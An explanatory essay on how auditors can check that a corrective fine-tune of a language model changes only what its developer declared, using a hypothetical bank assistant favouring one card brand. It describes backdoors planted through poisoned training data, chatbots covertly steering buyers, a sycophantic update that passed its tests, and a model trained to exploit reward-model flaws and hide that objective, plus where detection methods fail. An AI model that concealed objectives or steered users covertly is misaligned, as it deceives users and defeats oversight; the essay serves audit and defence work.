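# Verifying that a corrective fine-tune changes only what its developers claim

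## What is being verified, and what an auditor starts with

A corrective fine-tune is extra training that a developer gives a finished language model to remove a fault, such as giving dangerous instructions or advising customers differently depending on their names. Training on chosen examples reduces the fault. The developer then tells the model's users what the correction was for, but they also want to know whether it changed anything else. Training that removes a bias can also teach a model to recommend one company's products slightly more often. Both effects are stored in the same set of numbers, with nothing to mark which numbers produce which effect.

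Checking for undisclosed changes is harder than checking a file for tampering. Cryptographic fingerprints show whether two files are identical, but a corrected model should differ from the original, so a mismatch is not evidence of an undisclosed change. The auditor has to set aside the changes the developer announced and examine the rest.

### Models, and three ways to correct them

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before writing each token, the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

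p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a preference for a brand may exist only as a shift in the odds, which can be small. For example, suppose a model is about to name one of five card brands, each with probability 20%, and for simplicity that each brand name is a single token. Adding 0.23 to one brand's logit raises its probability to 24% and lowers the other four to 19% each, so no single answer would look odd.

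The calculation that produces the logits uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, often billions of them, which stay fixed while the model runs and are the same for every customer. The model computes activations inside its layers as it reads a particular text, so they change with each question.

A fine-tune may change all of a model's weights directly, or the developer may store the correction as a LoRA adapter. The adapter leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model runs with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Their small size makes adapters easier to train and send to customers, but they can still make harmful changes.

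A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to the activations at some layer each time the model runs, to push the behaviour in one direction, for example towards refusing. It doesn't change the weights. A filter is a separate component that reads the user's message before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks or rewrites it, without changing the model's weights or activations. An auditor who compares only the weights of two models will find no difference if the correction was a steering vector or a filter.

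### The verification task

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) calls one version of the task "update review". A team has a base model it trusts, a fine-tuned version from a supplier, and a short brief on what the update should change. The team must decide whether the update does something security-relevant that the brief does not cover. In Bulut's example, a company asks its supplier to move a coding model to a new internal web domain. The updated model then sends requests to a different host, which would look like an attack if the company had not asked for the change.

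The task covers corrections of every kind. The auditor starts with a base model M₀, a corrected model M₁ and a declared change D, which is the developer's account of what the correction does, written precisely enough to test. For a prompt x, let p₀(y | x) and p₁(y | x) be the probabilities that M₀ and M₁ give the answer y. For each prompt, D specifies the permitted range for p₁. On prompts that D does not concern, p₁ must match p₀ within a small tolerance. The auditor must decide whether p₁ falls outside the permitted range, either on particular prompts or on average over many, and whether the departure matters.

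Without the tolerance, almost every corrected model would fail, because fine-tuning nearly always changes probabilities unrelated to its purpose. The averaging covers cases like the card brand, where no single answer breaks a rule. Whether a departure "matters" depends on who is judging its consequences. Bulut considers only security, but a bank would also care about its customers' money.

Changes outside the declared one may come from an undisclosed objective or be side effects. An undisclosed objective is a consistent tendency that somebody put into the model on purpose and left out of the declared change. A side effect is a change that nobody intended. The two may look identical from outside. If a model recommends one card more often after a correction, someone may have paid for that, or the people who wrote the training examples may have used the first card that came to mind when they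 needed a name. Tests on the model can establish that the tendency exists and how large it is, but evidence about intent is more likely to be in the training data and the records of who supplied it. The bank will want either one removed, but it may want to change suppliers only if it finds an undisclosed objective.

Someone other than the original developer may be behind an undisclosed objective. Many organisations buy fine-tunes from a contractor or download them, and Bulut's attacker is either the supplier or someone who can add malicious examples to the supplier's training data. In the second case, the supplier may declare the change in good faith and still deliver a model that doesn't match the declaration. Some of these poisoned examples produce a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, such as containing a secret phrase, while others could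 produce a mild tendency that is always present.

The motive for making an undisclosed change can be ordinary. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a company that hosts a model and profits from every token. The company gains by fine-tuning the model to write needlessly long answers, as long as the result remains hard to distinguish from the model it advertised.

Bulut assumes that the team trusts the base model and that the brief is correct. If the base model already favoured one card, the corrected model would pass the comparison as long as the favouritism did not grow. If the declared change is vague, the question may be unanswerable, as the next example shows.

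### The bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank uses a language model as an assistant to recommend credit cards from five brands. The bank finds that the advice varies with the customer's name and asks a supplier to fix it. The supplier delivers a fine-tune and declares in one line that the assistant now gives equal advice whatever the customer's name. The update does that, but it also raises one card brand's share of recommendations from 20% to 24%.

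The fault the bank wants to fix is realistic, although the evidence is mixed. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 pieces of financial advice from GPT-4o, now an old model, for invented Indian customers who made the same request. When the profiles differed only in stated gender, the model's estimate of the customer's total resources after the advice was 46.8% higher for men. Women more often got suggestions about cautious saving, and men about investment. The gap shrank to 7.9% when the profiles also named a district. Studies that vary names instead of labels have conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several that found worse advice for names associated with minorities. It also lists a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical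 triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. In that replication, whether the model was asked to rate applicants or rank them made about as much difference as the names did. To find out whether its correction worked, the bank should therefore decide in advance which questions to ask both models, and in what form.

The supplier's one-line declared change doesn't specify the rate at which both groups should be recommended the card. Suppose customers fall into two equal groups by name, and the base model recommended the card to 24% of one group and 16% of the other, for an average of 20%. An update that recommends it to 24% of both groups delivers equal advice, as declared, but raises the card's overall share to 24%. The supplier could say that the rise is the correction. An update that recommends the card to 20% of both groups would also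 fit the declaration, without changing the overall share.

A better version would set the recommendation rate as well as require it to be equal across names: *for applications that differ only in the customer's name, the corrected model recommends what the base model recommends when the application carries no name, and everything else stays as it was.* The two models should then agree on prompts without names. If the card is recommended for 20% of these prompts before the update and 24% after it, the rise falls outside the declared change and the supplier should explain it. Mahajan's dataset similarly includes profiles with education, employment or caste left unspecified, which show what the model assumes by default.

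Four percentage points means one customer in every 25 who leaves with a different recommendation. Over a million recommendations, the favoured brand gains 40,000.

### What commercial steering does to buyers

The best recent evidence on whether recommendations change what people buy comes from bookselling. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so a participant who chose blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

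One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the first chat group, the bot only placed the sponsored books first. In the second, it tried to persuade participants to choose them. In the third, it did the same, but participants were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. In the fourth, the bot was instructed to persuade participants without their noticing.

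| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and those zeros account for most of the low scores. When the chatbot concealed its intent, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

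The label made little difference. Of the people who knew that the chatbot would promote certain books, 55.5% still took one, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant. Participants in the persuasion groups were also about as willing as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, which suggests that they had come to want it. Only about 5% changed their minds after the researchers explained the experiment.

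Chats were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the bot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. These are correlations, since the researchers did not control which tactics the bot used. Still, an auditor who searched a bank's transcripts only for praise of one card could miss a model that promotes that card mainly by sounding lukewarm about the other four.

Salvi and colleagues steered their chatbots with a system prompt, a block of written instructions placed before the conversation, rather than by fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore measure how a persuading model affects buyers, but not how well a fine-tune could install the same behaviour. A prompt is easier to audit than a fine-tune because anyone who obtains the prompt can read the instruction in it, whereas a model's weights contain no written instruction to read.

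The bank's 4-point shift is also far smaller than the persuasion effects in the table. It is close to the 4.4-point gap between the search page and the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, and the experiment could not distinguish that gap from chance. Salvi and colleagues chose groups of about 400 people to detect differences of roughly 10 points. A customer study of the same size would probably miss the shift the supplier caused at the bank.

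A suspicious customer has a defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a thirty-token request to the user's message removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. But the customer has to think of asking, and most people in the bookselling experiment saw no reason to.

The same question already arises for a widely used product. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts the product's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. None of the studies above suggests that the promise is false. But it concerns what a commercial change leaves unchanged, and outsiders have limited means of checking it.

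### What the auditor can reach

How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the inner workings), white-box access (weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune) and "outside-the-box" access (documentation, training data and other information about how the developer built the system). Plainer names avoid confusion, because papers define "grey-box" differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count logits and some activations as grey-box, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the word for logs and system prompts without any view of the model's internals.

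| Access | What the auditor sees | What it offers in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Answers to chosen questions | A count of how often each card comes up over many conversations |
| Logits | The score of every possible next token | The raised score of one brand at the point where the model names a card |
| Weights | All the numbers in the model, and its activations on any text | Possible traces of the change, including on questions that no tester thought to ask |
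| Training data | The examples behind the fine-tune | The examples that taught the preference, and perhaps where they came from |

An audit needs at least chat access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this minimum because chat access yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and because a model, unlike a human recruiter, will answer the same question as often as the auditor likes. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the auditor questions the same system that customers use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent identical shopping questions to ChatGPT's public website and, a fraction of a second later, to the programming interface that OpenAI sells to developers. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of their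 displayed source websites. The public page did not show logged-out visitors which model was answering. When the researchers asked the chatbot, it named a model, but they could not confirm the name.

The second weakness of chat access, as Charnock and colleagues point out, is that no sample of questions can cover everything a user might type. They add that such testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Access to logits improves precision, because the auditor reads the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. In the simplified five-brand case, one prompt would show the extra 0.23 on the favoured card, while a chat-only auditor would have to count recommendations over many conversations. Access to weights allows further methods, but the developer risks leaks of valuable property. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that even an auditor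 with the weights typically does not get the training data.

An organisation's access also depends on its position. If the supplier hands over the model as files, the bank holds the weights. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the bank may have only its logs and prompts, and a financial regulator investigating after a complaint may have only the chat window. Outsiders mostly get deeper access by agreement with the developer. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Some disclosure rules now affect outsiders' access too.

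The auditor needs the same level of access to both the base model and the corrected one. Developers often withdraw the old version when they release the new one, so an auditor who comes late may find only the corrected model. The bank should keep a working copy of the base model, or at least a large store of its answers to fixed questions. Without a record that one of five brands previously had a 20% share, an auditor would see nothing unusual in its current 24%.

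## Comparing the answers of the model before and after

An auditor with both versions of a model can put the same questions to each and compare the answers. This is behavioural differential testing. It works with chat access alone. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts, ideally by sampling what customers really ask.
2. Run both models on every prompt with identical settings, more than once, because answers vary.
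3. Score each answer. At the bank, a short script can record which card the model named. Vaguer qualities such as flattery need human readers or a second language model that acts as a judge.
4. Test whether the two sets of scores differ by more than chance would explain.
5. Set aside the declared change and examine what remains.

The result of the comparison can depend on the model's settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 pieces of medical advice, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Kaplan then asked the model whether it would take resources or influence beyond what its task needed. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of the same model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning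 off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A bank that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore miss a change like this.

Kaplan also compared each model with itself, a sensible first step in any audit. Two samples from the same model on 180 questions typically differed by about 3 points. A 3-point gap between a base model and a corrected one on a test of that size would therefore not be evidence of a change.

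### Paired prompts

The supplier declared that a customer's name no longer affects the advice. The bank can check this with paired prompts, which are identical except for one attribute. It writes each application twice, changing only the name, and compares the recommendations. It can test brands the same way, by swapping two brand names and leaving the fees and interest rates where they were. If the recommendations tend to follow the brand name instead of the terms, the model is responding to the brand.

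Counting changed answers can mislead, because models also change their answers when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they merely reworded one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. As a control, they recommend paraphrasing each prompt, altering about the same share of its tokens, and testing whether the edit of interest shifts the answers more than the paraphrase does. When they applied this control to an earlier medical benchmark that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. With the same control, they still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from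 their biographies.

The bank should also use several sets of names, because the choice of names can affect the measured bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the measured bias could even reverse direction depending on the cue.

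Paired prompts test only the promise of equal treatment. An assistant that recommended the favoured card to every customer would pass.

Passing a paired-prompt test also does not mean that the model has lost the association between names and decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The approval rates matched, but the activations differed, and by adding that difference back in the middle layers they could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction. They could also make the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. A bank that clears a model with paired prompts should repeat the test after every later fine-tune.

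### How many answers the bank needs

To look for the undeclared rise, the bank can ask both models for recommendations on applications without names, where the declared change predicts no difference. Let p₀ be the share of answers in which the base model recommends the favoured card, and p₁ the share for the corrected model. The number of answers needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

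The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%: if nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%: if the rise is real, the test detects it four times in five. For a rise from 20% to 24%,

n = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1824) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,680

A bank can afford to collect that many answers. Detecting a rise of 2 points instead of 4 would take about 6,500 answers per model, because halving the rise roughly quadruples the number needed. With only 200 answers per model, the bank could reliably detect only rises of about 12 points or more.

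The formula assumes that every answer is an independent draw from the questions customers ask. If the bank put 28 questions to each model 60 times, it would have its 1,680 answers but would learn little about how the models answer other questions. To address this, Kaplan treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit and compares the two models question by question, so that differences between easy and hard questions cancel. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this design could detect a shift of about 3 points when the model gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time. When the answers were more varied, the smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points.

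A result of "no significant difference" needs the same care. Suppose the bank collects its 1,680 answers per model, and the card appears in 20% of the base model's answers and 20.5% of the corrected model's. The 90% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1.8 to +2.8 points. If the tolerance in the declared change is 3 points, the corrected model passes. If it is 2 points, the test is inconclusive and the bank needs more answers.

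### Rare behaviour and many topics

Some undisclosed behaviour would appear in very few answers. If a model shows a behaviour at rate p, the chance of seeing none of it in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so an auditor who sees no cases in n answers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 answers, the auditor needs about 30,000 answers with no cases.

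Even then, the bound holds only for the kind of prompts the auditor sampled. Thirty thousand clean answers to ordinary card enquiries are no evidence against a backdoor triggered by a phrase that no ordinary customer types, but that the person who planted it can use at any time.

Auditors who don't know which topics a correction affected will want to test many of them, which produces more false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 topics at the 5% significance level, and the correction changed ten of them. With 80% power, the auditor detects eight of the ten. About 50 of the unchanged topics also come up as significant, so only about one in seven of the flagged topics actually changed.

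The strictest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. To detect shifts the size of the bank's, the auditor would then need about 5,100 answers per topic instead of 1,680, or more than five million from each model. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor ranks the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/1,000, and flags every topic up to that rank. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the flags should be false on average. The auditor could also retest the 58 topics flagged in the first round on fresh prompts, which takes fewer answers than the strictest remedy. That would leave about six real changes and two or three false alarms.

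### Setting aside the declared change

Once the auditor has found a significant difference, they compare the corrected model with the declaration. Under the fuller declaration proposed for the bank, a model that recommends the card in 24% of answers, with or without a name on the application, meets the requirement of equal treatment but misses the declared rate by 4 percentage points.

Whether a 4-point shift is suspicious depends on how much honest fine-tunes shift behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured safety-related behaviour in 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B. Training on tasks with no harmful purpose often changed this behaviour. In many categories the spread between fine-tunes was larger than the average shift, and on copyright both families became safer on average. A single figure for "normal"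 side effects would therefore not fit all these fine-tunes.

The bank therefore needs a clean reference fine-tune, known to contain nothing hidden. It could train the base model on examples of equal treatment written by its own staff, then measure how far the card's share moves. Kaplan's comparison with a model trained on correct medical advice similarly separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself. But one reference doesn't show how much clean fine-tunes vary. If five of them put the card's share anywhere between 17% and 25%, a share of 24% is unremarkable however many answers the bank collects.

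### When a judge model scores the answers

Deciding whether an answer manipulates the reader takes judgement, unlike counting card names, and auditors usually give that job to another language model. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tests how well such judges work. It defines ten categories of "hidden intentions", including false claims of expertise and emotional, political and commercial manipulation.

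For each category, instructions made a small open model misbehave on one topic and answer normally otherwise. In the commercial category, one version promoted Mercedes whenever it was asked about cars, and a second promoted Lenovo whenever it was asked about laptops. The full set had 4,000 prompts, 400 per category, and about half the answers contained the manipulation. Human annotators checked a tenth of them and agreed with the labels in 95% of the commercial cases.

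The judges worked under two conditions. In one, the prompt described the category to look for. In the other, it asked only whether the answer contained any manipulation. The results for commercial manipulation were:

| Judge | Missed, category described | Wrongly flagged, category described | Missed, no category given | Wrongly flagged, no category given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 13% | 4% | 32% |
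| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 18% | 14% | 27% |
| o3 | 64% | 9% | 44% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18% | 15% | 0% | 83% |

Across all ten categories, GPT-4.1 missed 12% with the description and 20% without it, but for commercial manipulation the description made all four judges miss more. Perhaps a judge given a definition of covert advertising is more likely to accept a plain recommendation. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often rationalized manipulative answers as harmless. The judges in the table are no longer the strongest available, but the newest of them, GPT-5.4, did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

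These error rates are worse than they look, because real manipulation is probably rare. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly manipulative. If π is the prevalence, or the share of all answers that are manipulative, then

precision = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

A judge that detects 90% of manipulative answers and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would be far better than any in the table. If 0.1% of answers were manipulative, 100,000 answers would contain 100 manipulative ones, and the judge would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean answers, so its precision would be 90/1,089, or about 8%. For GPT-4.1 with the category described, about one flag in 190 would be correct.

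An auditor can offset some of the judge's errors by also running it on the base model's answers. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both models' answers, the mistakes cancel when the auditor subtracts one flag rate from the other. Suppose a correction made 4% of answers manipulative where none were before. GPT-4.1 would flag 13% of the base model's answers and 15.2% of the corrected model's, and about 3,900 answers from each would be enough to detect the gap. The auditor would learn that something had changed, but not which answers were affected. The mistakes don't fully cancel if the correction also changes the model's style in a way that makes the judge more or less likely to flag its answers. Kaplan points out that the comparison also misses any change made up entirely of problems the judge can't recognize.

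Srivastav and colleagues also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because their models openly promoted one brand every time the topic came up, and the promotion was visible in a single answer. The bank's assistant names one reasonable card a little too often, and a judge reading one answer at a time cannot see that pattern.

### An update that passed its tests

These calculations depend on someone having thought to measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

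OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new model appeared to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the good test results and released the update.

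The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The side effect was unintended, but an outside auditor using the same tests would have passed a deliberate version of the same change. The A/B test was arguably worse than useless, because people tend to like flattery. A bank that judged its corrected assistant by customer satisfaction could make the same mistake, since the readers in the bookselling experiment were mostly content with the books they had been steered towards.

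OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let testers' unease block a release. But tests for known failures don't cover new ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. The company traced the habit partly to rewards it had used to train a "Nerdy" personality option. The habit had not shown up as a drop in any test score. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, which the company found after a safety researcher asked for the word to be included in an analysis.

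### Finding changes that nobody listed

One response is to test on real conversations and search the answers for anything new. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI finalized its predictions before looking at how the released model behaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecasts were much better than those of other methods when the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The bank's rise is below that threshold, at a factor of 1.2, but a bank that keeps its logs could replay them the same way and count the cards directly.

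Outside auditors rarely have such logs, so many use WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 WildChat prompts to pairs of models and compared two automatic ways of describing the differences. Model diffing means finding out what changed between two versions of a model.

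Two methods can compare the models using only their answers. In the simpler one, a language model reads each pair of answers and notes how they differ. Software then groups similar notes, and a language model sums up each group in one sentence. The other method runs both sets of answers through a separate "reader" model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's activations down into many features, each of which ideally has a recognisable meaning. It then reports the features that appear more often in one set.

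Kempf and colleagues measured the frequency and accuracy of the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears more in one model's answer than in the other's. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, the description correctly identifies which model shows more of the behaviour. They also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each description was, and recorded how many descriptions were confirmed on the data that had produced them. The methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interest, but the simpler one gave more abstract descriptions. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its description was that the newer version organised information in tables, while the autoencoder method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables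 had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Two of their tests used model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour to test detection methods. One was a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. That description was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, so a small or unlucky sample could have missed it. The other was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods found real side effects of the training, namely shorter answers, less detail and more errors, but neither found the assumption. The model never stated it in the sample, and few of the prompts gave it reason to. Both methods would probably miss a preference for one credit card in the same way, because few people in a general collection of chats ask which card to get.

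Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add firmer statistics. They group prompts by subject, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. A judge then tries to tell which model wrote each new answer, using only the proposed description. The researchers keep the descriptions that pass this test after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. When they instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, the method identified the persona in every run, even with prompts about other subjects, though these personas were strong changes that affected nearly every answer.

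Their case studies are closer to a real correction. After ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B, at least one about the capital of Albania, the model drifted towards Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts and described entertainers as political figures. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change. In another case, developers had trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, none of 135 proposed differences passed. On prompts that asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, because the model had become vaguer and less accurate. An auditor who used only the prompts about values and personality would have missed these changes.

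A fixed set of prompts therefore limits every method here, however good the statistics are. An auditing agent chooses each question based on earlier answers, so it can search more widely.

### When the base model is gone

If the developer has withdrawn the base model, the auditor can compare the corrected model with other companies' models. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) use a text encoder to turn each answer into a vector, then calculate the average distance between one model's answers and those of the other models. A judge also scores each answer for evasion and slanted framing.

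On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, the answers from DeepSeek-R1 stood out from those of the other models when DeepSeek hosted it, but not when Amazon did. The two versions were nearly indistinguishable on 100 questions about American politics. Similarly, the answers from Meta's own chatbot stood out on 50 questions about Meta, but those from the downloadable Llama 4 it runs on did not. Both comparisons used another host's copy in place of the missing base model. They show that the two services differ, but not whether the cause is a fine-tune, a system prompt or a filter.

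Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested the method's sensitivity by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measured deviation grew with DeepSeek's share of the mixture and was detectable after one pass through the training data.

For the bank, this is a poor substitute for its own base model. Different companies' models give different answers about credit cards for innocent reasons, and if their shares for the favoured brand ranged from 10% to 35%, a share of 24% would not stand out. The method also works only on subjects the auditor already suspects, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge.

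## Searching for a hidden objective by questioning the model

The bank can count card names because it already suspects that the problem involves cards. If the supplier's fine-tune had taught the assistant to talk customers out of complaining, the auditor would first have to discover the topic by questioning the model and following up on any odd answers. Researchers usually call what they are looking for a "hidden objective" or "hidden behaviour". It can be anything from a political loyalty to a habit of flattering the user.

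The auditor can begin by asking the model whether it has any unusual tendencies. Fine-tuned models sometimes describe these tendencies correctly. But a developer can train a model to deny them, so a denial is weak evidence that the model has none.

### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model run in a loop to question another model, the target, over many turns. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. The agent sends the target a message, reads the reply and records what it noticed in a research log. It also keeps a list of behaviours the target might have, which it tests with new prompts and revises. When its time is up, it reports its best guesses. At the bank, an agent might ask about a late refund, notice that the assistant steers the customer away from the complaints form, and then check whether it does the same when the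 complaint is about another company.

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses an auditor model and a judge model to test a target model. The auditor invents a situation from a short instruction and plays every part in it except the target's, including the user and any software the target tries to run. The target responds as it would to a real user. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour of interest.

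The scores depend heavily on how the auditor model is set up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding models would cheat on impossible tasks, and varied only the background material that the auditor received. Giving the auditor records of the target's results on a related test raised the average cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1 for one pairing of auditor and target. Giving it a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 for another pairing. The abstract of the paper about the related test produced most of the rise without any records. Neither kind of material consistently affected scores for sycophancy or for obeying harmful instructions.

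A Petri score therefore depends on the auditor model as well as the target, so the base model and the corrected one need to be audited with the same configuration. The conversations will still diverge because the auditor adapts to each reply, so it also makes sense to replay the most suspicious prompts word for word on both models.

### Questions outside the assistant's role

Developers train chat models on text in a fixed format, with special markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Training a model not to reveal something mainly affects what it writes in the assistant's turn. Auditors have three common ways to get around this training.

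*Prefilling* means writing the first words of the assistant's reply and letting the model continue. The bank's auditor could start the reply with "The card I was trained to recommend is". A model will name some card whether or not it was trained to favor one, so the auditor should give the base model the same opening and compare how often the two models name each card.

*Sampling the user's turn* means giving the model the marker that opens a user's message and letting it write the message. The message may resemble the conversations in the fine-tuning data. If the model repeatedly writes messages from customers asking about the same card, that may be a clue to a hidden objective.

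*Raw text completion* leaves out the markers. The auditor supplies the beginning of an ordinary text, such as a report about the assistant's strange behaviour, and the model continues it. An auditor with only a chat window can't use any of these techniques, because the service adds the markers itself.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried such techniques in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where they had teams of researchers try to find out what was wrong with a model. The model was a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the training covered 52 invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to conceal its objective when questioned.

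Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts through a programming interface, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

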